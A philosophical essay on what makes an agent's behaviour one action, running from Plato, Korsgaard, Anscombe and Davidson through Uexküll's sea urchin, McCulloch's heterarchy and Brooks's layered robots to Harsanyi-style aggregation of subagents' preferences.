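Plato describes a city with three classes: rulers who deliberate, soldiers who defend it, and farmers and craftsmen who supply its needs. He argues that a soul has three corresponding parts, which are reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. He assumes that nothing can do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and toward the same object. Yet a thirsty man can want to drink and also hold himself back. So the part that wants to drink must differ from the part that refuses. (Ockham used a similar argument for two souls.)

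To distinguish spirit from appetite, Plato tells the story of Leontius, who sees corpses lying near the executioner. He longs to look and is disgusted with himself. He covers his face for a while, then runs up to the corpses with his eyes wide open, cursing his eyes and telling them to take their fill. Plato argues that because Leontius's anger opposes his desire, the two must come from different parts of the soul.

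Korsgaard calls one way of understanding such a struggle the combat model. In this model, reason and passion are forces in a person, and what she does depends on which wins. Korsgaard objects that a victory by one force doesn't explain why the result is the *person's* action. If the person is identical with reason, a victory for passion is something that happens to her. If she is a third thing that chooses between the two, it is unclear what she could base the choice on.

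On the constitution model, which Korsgaard prefers, the parts have roles in a procedure. Appetite proposes an action, reason decides whether to do it, and spirit carries out the decision. When this procedure produces a movement, the whole person acts, just as a city acts when its officials follow its laws. If a few Spartans attack some Athenians on their own initiative, Sparta has not gone to war.

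Since reason decides, this model seems to include a director after all, but Korsgaard's claim is about reason's authority, which does not depend on whether reason in fact controls the other processes. A weak magistrate has the right to speak for a city even when people ignore her, and a general who seizes the city does not gain that right by making everyone obey him.

Plato's text gives some support to both models. In Book IV, he uses the language of combat when he says that spirit takes up arms on reason's side and that the two keep watch over appetite in case it grows too strong. But he also says that a person is temperate when all three parts agree that reason should rule, and that a just person becomes one instead of many and only then acts. Korsgaard takes her model from these last passages.

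### Plans

Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He is restless, so he goes for a walk. A book in a shop window attracts him and he goes in, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking anything, and his head hurts too much to study.

Jeremy could give a sensible answer to "Why?" at every stage. He walked to clear his head and entered the shop to look at the book. But his evening is not one action, because he never stays with an end long enough for the next step to serve it. Steps that each have a reason make up one action only if something keeps those reasons tied to one end.

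Michael Bratman's account of plans, first set out in 1987, explains how people do this. Suppose someone likes Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally well and can afford only one holiday. She can't choose between them by judging which is better. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, the question is settled, so she stops deliberating and can book a hotel there. Like the decision at noon to make tea at four, her plan leaves details for later. Each intention she then adds has to fit the rest of the plan and provide the means it requires.

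A plan can coordinate her actions only if it is stable. If she expected to change her mind every morning, she would have no reason to book the hotel, and nobody could arrange to meet her there. She may still reconsider if a hurricane is approaching. Bratman added in his early work that people should resist the temptation to abandon an intention if, by the time the plan was due to end, they would regret having abandoned it.

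A plan is therefore a hierarchy of ends that a person holds over time. In Bratman's account it is also a state that controls her conduct, so it belongs to a hierarchy of control as well. Here the two kinds of hierarchy plausibly have the same structure, because she reserves the hotel for the sake of the holiday, and her intention to take the holiday leads her to reserve it.

Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that future-directed intentions deserve this special place. Someone who is making an omelette must get eggs because making an omelette requires them. In his view, the same means-end requirement applies to someone planning a holiday that is months away, so she needs no additional rules for plans. Tenenbaum may be right about what rationality demands, but she still needs some way to remember in March what she decided in January, and the requirement doesn't provide one.

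### What moves the arm

An agent's order of reasons sets the standard for what she does, but it cannot physically move anything. In both respects it resembles a shopping list. Anscombe compares a man who goes round town with such a list to a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list has butter on it and his basket contains margarine, he has made a mistake in what he did. If the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list.

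Anscombe took from Aquinas the description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". In one sense this is a claim about form, that the pumping man's grasp of what he is doing makes his movements a case of poisoning and not just of keeping his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars disagree about whether she also thought such knowledge produces the movement.

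Anscombe did reject one kind of producer, an inner act of will that starts the movement and contains the real intention. It is less clear whether she also denied that reasons can be causes. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, finds that when she first separates reasons from causes, she argues only that some reasons are not "mental causes", meaning items in a person's consciousness, or events the person perceives, that lead the person to act. She then says that a motive is not a cause at all, which seems to rule out reasons as causes, though Speaks is unsure whether she still means only mental causes. Either way, her account leaves room for a process that implements the order of reasons, including one the agent is unaware of.

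Davidson argued that explaining an action by the agent's reason requires a claim about what caused it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson held that wanting a haircut is Larry's reason because that desire *causes* him to go, and he challenged anyone who left causes out to explain the difference in another way.

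Some philosophers have tried to do so by asking what the agent would have done in different circumstances. If Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, not because it is delicious, then she would have eaten it even if it had tasted dull, and would have left it if it had been bad for her. They say these facts depend on the purposes that structure her action, not on causes. It is a good test, but if two people differ in what they would have done, some present difference between them presumably explains why.

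The agent's own answers can't settle what his order of reasons is either, because, as Speaks points out, people deceive themselves about why they act. A man may sincerely say that he visits his rich aunt out of affection and be wrong. If there is a truth about his order of reasons that he doesn't know, it must depend on more than what he would say.

Some explanations that appeal to an aim are not causal. In an example that Kelley borrows, someone aims to please God, and God is pleased that he has the aim, so he succeeds just by having it. Moving an arm takes more than having an aim. A man with a numb arm may aim to pump and have every reason to, but the handle won't move.

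### The climber who lets go

Causes alone are not enough either, as the example of the suitor whose knees gave way showed. In Davidson's own example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, but he doesn't loosen it on purpose.

A second climber lets go in order to get rid of the other man. If asked why he is opening his hand, he can give a reason, while the first climber can say only that his nerves failed. The order of reasons distinguishes the two cases, although a causal theorist will want to know what makes it true that the second man opened his hand for that reason.

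One common answer appeals to feedback. If the rope had been sticky, the second climber would have opened his hand wider. If he had noticed that a latch fastened the rope to his hips, he would have stopped, because opening his hand would not have served his goal. The first climber's fingers would have gone slack in either case.

Feedback doesn't cover every case. Davidson also describes a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. He fired on purpose and caused the death he wanted, but he didn't kill the victim intentionally. One proposal is that an intentional result must come about roughly as the agent planned, which this death did not. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the problem of deviant causes, and some think that non-causal theories face parallel difficulties.

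The most useful idea here is that each step must be sensitive to the end for which the agent takes it. This sensitivity separates the two climbers. It also gives the "because" in "she is pouring because she is making tea" a testable meaning, since she stops pouring if the visitor cancels. Some process in the agent must be responsible for this sensitivity, but a single process need not be responsible for all of it. One process might respond to a sticky rope and another to a change of plan.

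### Leontius looks

Acting against one's own judgement is a harder case for Korsgaard's version than for Anscombe's. Leontius thinks he should not look at the corpses, but he uncovers his face, runs toward them and opens his eyes, all in order to look. This is a single, well-organised action, with an order of reasons like the one in the pump example.

Anscombe can accept this, because a chain of reasons only has to end in something that shows what the agent finds desirable about what he wants. This need not be what he judges best, and she insists that good things come in many kinds. If Leontius says that the sight fascinates him, we understand what he is after, even if we agree with him that he shouldn't pursue it.

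If people act only when their own principle governs them as a whole, it is hard to see how Leontius acts at all. Korsgaard replies that actions can be defective. A person ruled by appetite still has a constitution, as a badly governed city does, so he acts, but less fully than someone whose parts are in order.

This is a plausible account of how far an action expresses the whole person, but it doesn't explain the action's unity. However divided Leontius may be, his running and his looking belong together as completely as the movements of a calm man walking over to see a statue, and his hierarchy of ends explains why. His constitution bears instead on whether all of him backs the action.

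### The agent among her states

Korsgaard's complaint against the combat model closely resembles an objection to causal theories of action called the problem of the disappearing agent. This problem is a form of the difficulty that Aguilar calls the absent agent. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, describes it as the worry that if a person's mental states cause her movements, she is merely an arena where mental and physical events take place.

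David Velleman accepted a form of the charge, because a person can disown any ordinary desire that moves her. He looked for a state she could not disown, which could therefore play the agent's role, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman instead proposed policies about which desires to count as reasons when deliberating. A person with a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge has taken a stand against it. Because such policies also help make her the same agent over time, Bratman thinks they have the authority to determine where she stands.

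Alfred Mele, who defends the causal theory, replies that someone who acts half-heartedly still acts. A woman who makes tea for a guest she resents may not stand behind what she is doing, but she is still the one making the tea. In his view, Velleman has shown at most that the agent is *shrinking*, and the causal theory was never meant to describe people at their best.

McAdam thinks the problem is more basic. Bears reach for food without deliberating or having policies, so extra layers of reflection can't explain how a movement caused by a state of the bear is a movement made by the bear. Some causal theorists think this question is confused. For them, acting just *is* moving because of one's beliefs and desires, and asking why that is so is like asking why water is H₂O. McAdam answers that such an identity has to fit what people already know about the thing, and they know that an agent is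 in control of what she does.

His own solution starts with an analogy to football. A quarterback throws, a receiver catches and runs into the end zone, and the *team* scores. What the players do counts as something the team does because the rules give them roles in pursuing its ends. Similarly, he argues, an animal's parts have functions that serve the good of the whole animal. The function of desire is to track that good and move the animal toward it, so when desire moves the bear's paw, that counts as the bear moving it.

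This account keeps the causes and explains how they can be the agent's own. But digestion also serves the good of the whole animal, and it isn't something the animal does, so McAdam must rely heavily on the particular function of desire to distinguish action from digestion. Leontius's desire to look at corpses seems a poor guide to his good. McAdam could call that a malfunction, but then he has to explain why a movement produced by a malfunctioning part is still the agent's own.

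Followers of Anscombe avoid the problem by not starting from states. In "she is filling the kettle because she is making tea", the woman is the subject of both clauses, so the explanation doesn't leave her out. Douglas Lavin's *Action as a form of temporal unity* (2016) defends this approach. On his reading of Anscombe, an action is a material process that is itself an exercise of reason, and we should resist the demand to explain it in terms that don't already involve agents.

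A causal theorist will say that this assumes what needed explaining. It does, but Lavin can fairly ask why every explanation of action must begin from things that don't act. Both sides could be right about the tea example. A complete list of the states and movements in the woman's kitchen would not name her, even though she is there, just as a list of throws and catches need not name the team.

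## Goal-directed behaviour without a director

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used to say that when a dog runs, the dog moves its legs, but when a sea urchin runs, the legs move the sea urchin. He meant that a sea urchin can get away from an enemy even though no part of it organises the escape. If he was right and the escape is goal-directed, this case refutes the claim that a goal-directed agent must have a director.

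### The reflex republic

A sea urchin is covered in spines, soft tube feet for climbing, and several kinds of tiny pincers, some venomous. Uexküll held that each of these organs has its own complete reflex and works without direction from any centre. When a starfish comes near, its scent makes the spines move apart, and the venomous pincers bite the starfish's feet.

A sea urchin's pincers seize almost any object that touches them, but never the urchin's own tube feet. People avoid biting their tongues because pain acts through the central nervous system to stop the jaw. Uexküll proposed that the urchin's skin instead contains a substance that blocks the reflex when two patches of skin meet, but is too dilute to do so when a foreign object touches the skin. He called the animal a "reflex republic" because its organs coexist without central control.

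Futility Closet's *Getting Around* (2021) quotes Konrad Lorenz's description of the experiment behind Uexküll's saying. Uexküll broke a sea urchin in half and sanded the inside of both halves to remove the nervous system and the system that works the tube feet. He then held the halves together with a spring clasp. The spines still moved in coordination, and the urchin still fled from a starfish in what Lorenz called "a panic spreading among the spines".

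Lorenz's claim that the sanding removed the whole nervous system is probably too strong, because sea urchins also have a fine net of nerves in the skin outside the shell. But a net spread over the whole surface is not a director, so the experiment is still good evidence that the spines can coordinate without a centre.

The sea urchin is weaker evidence about goals. It can flee from wherever it is, but Lorenz doesn't report what it did when something blocked its way. Uexküll thought that nobody would attribute a goal to a sea urchin, and that its organs work together because they follow a plan of nature. Aquinas said something similar about the sheep, which he thought was directed by God, the author of its nature. Most biologists would now credit natural selection with the urchin's design, but selection doesn't direct the spines while the urchin is fleeing.

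Without a director, an agent's processes can conflict. Uexküll described a hen that had hatched a brood of white chicks and one black chick of her own breed. When the black chick peeped, she rushed toward it, but when she saw it among the white chicks, she pecked at it. The sound and sight of the same chick triggered opposite responses, rescue and attack, and nothing in the hen connected them. An agent without a director therefore needs some other arrangement to determine which process gives way.

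### Preferences in a circle

Warren McCulloch's *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945) describes goal-directed behaviour without a director. It treats every purposive activity as a feedback loop through nerves, muscles and senses. To choose between two activities, an animal needs a loop for each and a connection through which one loop can shut off the other.

Suppose a rat prefers eating (A) to drinking (B), drinking to warming itself (C), and warming itself to eating. With ⊣ meaning "shuts off", the connections are:

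A ⊣ B ⊣ C ⊣ A

If the rat has food and water, the eating loop shuts off the drinking loop, so the rat eats. If it has water and a heater, it drinks. If it has a heater and food, it warms itself. McCulloch needed only six neurons for a net that produces these choices.

No scale of value can describe these choices. If each activity had a value *v*, the rat's choices would require *v*(A) > *v*(B) > *v*(C) > *v*(A), which would make *v*(A) greater than itself. None of the three can be the rat's highest good, because the rat prefers one of the others to it. McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy of values. He also showed that one can draw the wiring of a hierarchy on a flat sheet without any lines crossing, whereas the circular net needs one crossing unless it is drawn on the surface of a doughnut.

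McCulloch thus proved that a very simple nervous system *could* have circular preferences. He says that studies of aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes have found such preferences under constant conditions, but he cites none. It is a separate question whether having them is rational, given that a trader could exploit them.

His argument also concerns choices between two things at a time. If the rat has food, water and a heater at once, eating shuts off drinking. Warming is then free to shut off eating, which lets drinking start again. The rat might switch from one to another all day and finish nothing, like Korsgaard's Jeremy on the evening before his exam.

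The rat has no highest value, but it could still have a director, such as a single central process that looks up its three preferences in a table and controls its behaviour accordingly. It is also possible to have a highest value without a director. In McCulloch's net for a hierarchy, the dominant loop can shut off all the others, but it doesn't control what they do when it leaves them running.

### Brooks's robots

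Robots provide a clearer case because we know exactly what is inside them. In the 1980s, most builders of mobile robots divided the work among a chain of programs. One turned sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, another used the model to plan, and others carried out the plan and drove the motors. All the programs had to be built before the robot could do anything.

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the control problem into eight levels according to what the robot should be able to do. At the lowest level, the robot avoids contact with objects. At the second it wanders without hitting anything, and at the third it looks for distant places it might reach and heads for them. Higher levels add map-making, reasoning about objects and planning. Brooks built and debugged a complete control system for the lowest level, then added further layers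 on top without ever altering it.

Each layer links sensing to movement in its own way and consists of small modules that send one another messages along wires. A module acts on the latest message to arrive, and messages often get lost. No module in a layer controls the others. Floreano and Mattiussi, in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, note that such a module uses no global clock or memory and no central model.

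One module, called Avoid, receives a force and a heading. The force combines pushes away from every point the sonar detects, each weakening with the square of the distance. Avoid treats the heading as a pull, adds it to the force and sends out the resulting direction. Suppose the robot is heading for a doorway and there is a chair slightly to one side of its path. As the robot gets close, the push from the chair bends its path away. Once the chair is behind it, the pull toward the doorway dominates again, so the robot gets round the chair although no module planned a detour.

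A higher layer can affect a lower one either by suppression, which replaces a message on its way into a module, or by inhibition, which blocks a message on its way out. For example, when the exploring layer finds a distant place to visit, it sends the Avoid module a heading toward that place, which replaces the random heading from the wandering layer. If the exploring layer fails to produce a heading in time, the random one gets through and the robot wanders. The lower layers run the same way throughout and have no information about the layers above them.

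In a 1991 essay, "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own model. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory that collected empty drink cans, illustrates this. When its wheels had brought it up to a can, the arm's own controller detected that the wheels had stopped and began to reach. This coordinated the arm with the wheels without the arm receiving a command to reach.

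The behaviour of these robots was fairly simple. In 1986, Brooks had a robot that wandered around laboratories and computer rooms, and he hoped to build one that would map the offices and do simple tasks with an arm. His approach worked well for moving around without collisions. It worked less well for detailed mapping and for learning complex actions, and many later designers put a planner above the fast layers. So the robots show that an agent can reach a doorway without a central model, but they don't show that it could plan hours ahead without one.

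### Is suppression a form of direction?

Brooks's robots do contain a hierarchy of control. When the exploring layer replaces the heading that Avoid receives, it sets a target for a lower process, much as the upper loop set the tilt of the teapot. The order is also permanent, because the exploring layer can override the wandering layer but not the reverse, so the robots aren't heterarchies as defined here. Inhibition is a weaker form of control, since blocking a message stops a process without giving it a new target.

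A hierarchy of control can work without a director at the top. In Brooks's robot, the exploring layer only sets a heading. The lower layers avoid chairs without instructions from it, and would still do so if someone removed it. Brooks decided which layers can override others, but that doesn't make him the director, because he isn't steering the robot when it goes around a chair.

This also matters for unity of action. Avoid adds the pushes to the heading, so the robot would swerve differently if the doorway were somewhere else. The swerve is therefore sensitive to the robot's destination, as the second climber's grip was sensitive to his end, although no single process directs both the journey and the swerve. However, the robot would also swerve if it were only wandering, and it has no reasons that could answer Anscombe's question "Why?" The parts of its goal-directed behaviour fit together,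 but that may not be enough to make the behaviour an action.

Even a permanent order of layers may be unnecessary. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as a collection of simple agents, none of which has a mind of its own. In one of his examples, an agent called See has to count the blocks in a pile. To get a better view, it needs an agent called Move to push the front block aside, but Move needs See to check that nothing is in the arm's way. Each works for the other, so neither can be on top. Arbib, in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, traces the use of "heterarchy" for such structures back to McCulloch, and notes that Minsky and Seymour Papert had already stressed them in 1972. The example convincingly describes how skills depend on one another, but it doesn't explain why anyone wants the blocks counted.

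### A director outside the animal

In all these cases, the processes that matter are inside the agent. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that goal-directed behaviour does need a hierarchy, but that its upper level may be outside the agent. On their account, goal-directed behaviour occurs when a larger field directs a smaller thing within it. For example, sunlight surrounds a sunflower and directs its turning. They also regard a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it. Neither the light nor the gravity intends anything.

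Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to keep its course over stones and through grass. When Dacke and colleagues fitted beetles with headshields that hid the sky, the beetles could not navigate away from the pile. Babcock and McShea accept that a beetle needs eyes, a brain and legs. But those parts alone can't provide new information about which way to go, and a stored sequence of leg movements would fail as soon as something knocked the beetle off course.

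This argument gives strong support to the claim that the beetle needs information from outside, but weaker support to the claim that the sky directs it. Babcock and McShea define control broadly: A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. In that sense the sky does control the beetle's path. But a director, as defined here, also determines what end the processes serve, and the same sky could guide a beetle toward the pile. In an even clearer case, described by Uexküll, brightly coloured moths fly away when they hear a high-pitched sound like a bat's, while camouflaged ones settle. The field of sound is the same for both, so the difference in their behaviour must come from the moths.

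Babcock and McShea distinguish being directed from being an agent. When a rip current carries a swimmer out to sea, she is goal-directed, but the movement is not her own act. If she swims out to get away from noisy children, she is acting as an agent, because her wants control her movement. They suppose that these wants are large patterns of activity in her brain, which direct smaller centres of movement within them. So they think agency requires internal direction, although an agent can contain many such patterns side by side.

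They also conclude that external direction makes a thing less of an agent. By their measure, a bacterium swimming toward food has less agency than one moving aimlessly where there is no food to guide it, and a beetle that cannot see the sky has more than one that can. They accept these results, along with the claim that a hurricane has some agency. But a woman pouring tea is no less of an agent when she watches the spout than when her eyes are shut. The measure seems to capture independence from the surroundings better than it captures guidance.

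Something that returned to its course without a larger field directing it would count against field theory. Babcock and McShea mention that some researchers think insects navigate by internal information, and a convincing case of that kind would be a counterexample. A possible engineered counterexample is a submarine that steers by gyroscopes and accelerometers. After something pushes it off course, these instruments measure its movements and its computer steers it back, with no signal from outside. A small device directs the much larger vessel around it. Defenders of field theory could call some activity in the electronics a field, but if they count whatever does the directing as a larger field, no observation can refute the theory.

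### Many goals in one organism

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama locate the source of goals in the whole organism. An animal has a network of habits that support one another, and it maintains these habits partly by using them. A goal, on this view, is a tension in that network. They compare a goal to a valley that a ball rolls toward on an elastic sheet, which changes shape as the ball moves.

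In their main illustration, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in his favourite glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, and the nearby shop has run out, but a café has some. He then looks for the glass in a cabinet, but finds it by the sink. When one means fails, he tries another, and if all of them failed, he would have to give up on the drink and pursue another goal. The drink also satisfies his thirst, his nostalgia and his wish to feel at ease with people, so it belongs to several branches of his goals.

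Barandiaran and Rama call this a heterarchy and cite McCulloch, but McCulloch's circle has no highest value, whereas they put the maintenance of the whole organisation at the top, as the only goal that serves no further goal. They also draw the goals as a hierarchy, which they describe as a simplification. In their account, the organism has a highest goal but no process at the top to direct it, because no node in the network of habits stands for self-maintenance.

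Barandiaran and Rama test the idea on a well-known mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months old. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A. They explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and a short-term memory of the toy at B. Infants do better if they stand up for the B trials instead of sitting, which would be surprising if the reach carried out a central belief about where the toy is. But infants usually stop making the mistake at around 12 months, which could mean that they are developing a process that can overrule the habit.

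Barandiaran and Rama hold that persistence and plasticity are not enough for real purposes, because failure must also matter to the system. Failure doesn't matter to a washing machine stuck in one program, or to a robot that halts after a task whether or not it has succeeded. A falling rock has no goals, while a machine, they hold, has goals that come from its designer or user. Brooks's robot would therefore have no purposes of its own, and the submarine's goals would belong to the navy.

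They exclude such cases by definition, so their account is hard to refute with a clever machine. But they make one testable prediction, that truly purposive behaviour shows pink noise, a pattern of fluctuation in which slower changes are larger than faster ones in a regular proportion. An animal that plainly pursued goals without this pattern would count against their account. Finding the pattern would be weaker evidence for it, because the pattern also occurs in electronic components.

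A person who sacrifices her own organisation for a goal is a harder case for them. If a woman gives up sugar, they can say that she works against one habit to maintain the rest. But suppose she runs into a burning house to rescue a stranger and expects to die there. She tries the door, finds it locked and climbs through a window, so her behaviour is as flexible and persistent as the guest's search for ginger ale. They could say that she is being true to herself, but then "self-maintenance" no longer requires any part of her to survive.

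## One agent as an agreement among its parts

A woman who runs into a burning house to save a stranger presumably also wants to live. Some theorists would describe her as a group of subagents, parts with their own goals that together determine what she does. Plato's comparison of the soul to a city and Aquinas's account of reason's "politic" rule over the passions anticipate this view, but both put reason in charge. Economists and AI researchers have since asked whether the parts could act as one by agreement, with none of them in charge.

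A part has a goal here if it ranks options. An agreement is an arrangement that settles what the whole does when the parts' rankings differ, and that leaves each part better off, by its own ranking, than having none. The woman's parts can have such an agreement without discussing anything.

### Harsanyi's sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the basic theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He was writing about societies and their members, but the proof works just as well for a person and her parts.

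It concerns choices between gambles. An agent ranks gambles by expected utility if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions, which for a person and her parts become:

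1. The whole ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. So does each part.
3. If every part ranks gamble A at least as high as gamble B, so does the whole. If, in addition, some part ranks A strictly higher, so does the whole. (Economists call this the strong Pareto condition.)

If all three hold, the whole ranks gambles by a weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities:

*U*(*p*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σₓ *p*(*x*) *u*ᵢ(*x*)

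Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that gamble *p* gives outcome *x*, *u*ᵢ(*x*) is that outcome's utility to part *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a positive weight. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on AI that serves many people, points out that Harsanyi's own third condition was weaker. He required only that the whole be indifferent whenever every part is. That condition also allows zero or negative weights, so the whole could count a part's satisfaction against an option.

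Suppose a tired woman has a free evening. One part of her values rest and another values getting her letters written.

| Evening | Utility to the resting part | Utility to the working part |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 10 | 0 |
| Letters | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the whole woman values sleep at 30, letters at 20 and an evening worthless to both parts at 0. A coin toss between sleep and letters is then worth 25 to her and 5 to each part. A mixed evening, with some of each, is also worth 5 to each part. Since both parts are indifferent between the toss and the mixed evening, she must be too, so the mixed evening is worth 25 to her. The formula gives the same answer with weights of 3 and 2, since 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 25. If a nap made the letters go better, so that the mixed evening was worth 7 to each part, she would value it at 35 and choose it.

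The theorem excludes some rules that look reasonable, such as judging each option by how the worse-off part does. That rule would value sleep, letters and the toss at 0 each and the mixed evening at 5, though neither part prefers the mixed evening to the toss. Egalitarians have objected to Harsanyi's result for excluding rules of this kind. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit the objection to John Rawls and its extension to risky choices to Peter Diamond. The objection has much less force inside one person, because few people think a woman owes fairness to her wish for sleep in the way that citizens may be owed equal treatment.

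The weights of 3 to 2 do not show that rest has more power over her than work, because the weights depend on how we scale each part's utilities. If we multiply all the resting part's utilities by ten and divide its weight by ten, every choice stays the same. Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that critics have long complained that nobody can separate the weights from the utility scales.

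Real parts do not have to meet the conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when the conditions nearly hold, the whole's utility is nearly a weighted sum of the parts' utilities.

The first condition is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to explain unity, because it requires the whole to have consistent preferences already. Harsanyi proved what a unified agent must be like if it respects its parts, but not that parts with different goals will become a unified agent.

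### When the parts expect different things

Harsanyi's gambles also have probabilities that everyone accepts, as in roulette. The parts of one animal may not share such probabilities. Uexküll's hen treated the same black chick as her own when she heard it and as an intruder when she saw it.

Suppose someone has invited the woman to a party. One part of her likes crowds and is 90 per cent sure the party will be crowded. Another part likes quiet and is 90 per cent sure the party will be quiet. For each part, the kind of party it likes is worth 10, the other kind is worth −10, and staying at home is worth 1. Each part expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from going, so both favour going.

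If we give the parts equal weight and add up their utilities, a crowded party and an empty one are each worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the whole, while staying at home is worth 2. The whole therefore stays at home whatever it believes about the crowd, even though both parts prefer going to the party.

Unequal weights can fix this choice. If the part that likes crowds has four times the weight of the other, the whole will go as long as it thinks a crowd is likely enough. But with those weights, the whole will go against a unanimous preference in some other choice. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979. If a group forms its probabilities from its members' probabilities and, separately, its utilities from their utilities, it cannot always respect unanimous choices unless one member is a dictator.

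Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion using Leonard Savage's theory of choice, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Suppose the whole must prefer one option to another whenever every part strictly prefers it. If the parts' beliefs and values also meet certain technical independence conditions, the only solution is a dictatorship. Requiring the strong Pareto condition instead leaves no solution, because a dictator that is indifferent between two options will ignore a part that prefers one of them. Without the independence conditions, other solutions may exist.

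In these theorems, a "dictator" is a part whose preferences always match those of the whole, even if it causes nothing the whole does. A courtier who shared every preference of the king would count as a dictator too. So the theorems do not show that parts with different beliefs need a director.

They may instead show that unanimity is sometimes a poor guide. The two parts of the woman agree about the party only because they disagree about who will be there. Mongin (2017) calls this *spurious* unanimity and stresses that it can arise even when everyone is reflective and has good reasons. The problem is how the members' reasons differ.

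Economists can therefore keep the weighted sum by requiring the whole to respect fewer agreements. Mongin and Pivato distinguish respecting preferences *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome, from respecting them *ex post*, once the outcome is known. Ex post, the woman's parts disagree, since one enjoys any given party and the other hates it. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group need follow a unanimous preference only if its members also agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then average both beliefs and values. This rule seems sensible for an observer judging on the parts' behalf, but less attractive as an agreement among them, because both parts wanted to go to the party.

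### More influence for the better predictor

Andrew Critch's *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead kept the requirement to respect what each part expects in advance and dropped the requirement that the whole have one fixed set of priorities.

Critch looked for a policy, meaning a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations, that no other policy could improve on for one part without making it worse for another, each part judging by its own beliefs. He proved that such a policy acts at every stage as if it were maximising a weighted sum in which the weights change. After observations *h*, the weight of part *i* is proportional to

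*w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*h*),

where *w*ᵢ is its starting weight and *P*ᵢ(*h*) is the probability it gave to those observations beforehand.

Suppose the woman goes to the party and also has to decide how to spend the following evening. Company is worth 10 to the part of her that likes crowds and 0 to the other part. Solitude is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and seeing one friend is worth 6 to each. With equal, fixed weights, she would see the friend. But both parts would rather have the choice depend on the party, with company the next evening if the party is crowded and solitude if it is nearly empty. Each is 90 per cent sure of getting its way, so each expects 9 instead of 6.

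If the party turns out to be crowded, the starting weights change from 1:1 to 9:1. Company is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the woman as a whole, while the friend is worth 6 and solitude 1. To an observer, she seems to have changed her priorities because of what she saw.

The parts have in effect made a bet. They cannot both be right to expect 9, so their agreement is still spurious in Mongin's sense, but Critch's policy uses it instead of setting it aside. If ten such predictions in a row went the same way, the part that likes crowds would have about 3.5 billion times the influence of the part that likes quiet. The second part would lose nearly all its influence because it predicted badly, even though its preference for quiet was not mistaken.

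The losing part also has a reason to back out once the party is crowded. It would no longer choose what it accepted in advance, so something has to hold it to the agreement.

### A committee with vetoes

McCulloch's rat, whose preferences run in a circle, can be exploited by a *money pump*. A trader could give it food for its water and a crumb, then a heater for the food and another crumb, and then water for the heater and a third crumb. The rat would have its water back but would have lost three crumbs. Theorists often argue from such cases that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising a single utility function.

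John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) contains an argument that this does not follow. Wentworth, who works on the theory of artificial agents, considers a committee that makes a change only if every member accepts it. The pizza example that he and David Lorell used four years later illustrates both this argument and their reply to it. The two men have to share a pizza, and its topping has the following utilities for them:

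| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap the pizza they have for another only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John vetoes it, or anchovy for mushroom, because David does. Likewise, John vetoes swapping pepperoni for anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse.

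No trader can use this committee as a money pump. Every swap it accepts raises both men's utilities, so no series of swaps can return it to its starting point.

No utility function describes the committee's choices, because its preferences are what economists call incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options have no ranking. The committee won't trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, and the same is true of pepperoni and anchovy. If we gave two toppings the same number whenever the committee won't trade either for the other, mushroom and pepperoni would both equal anchovy and therefore each other, even though the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

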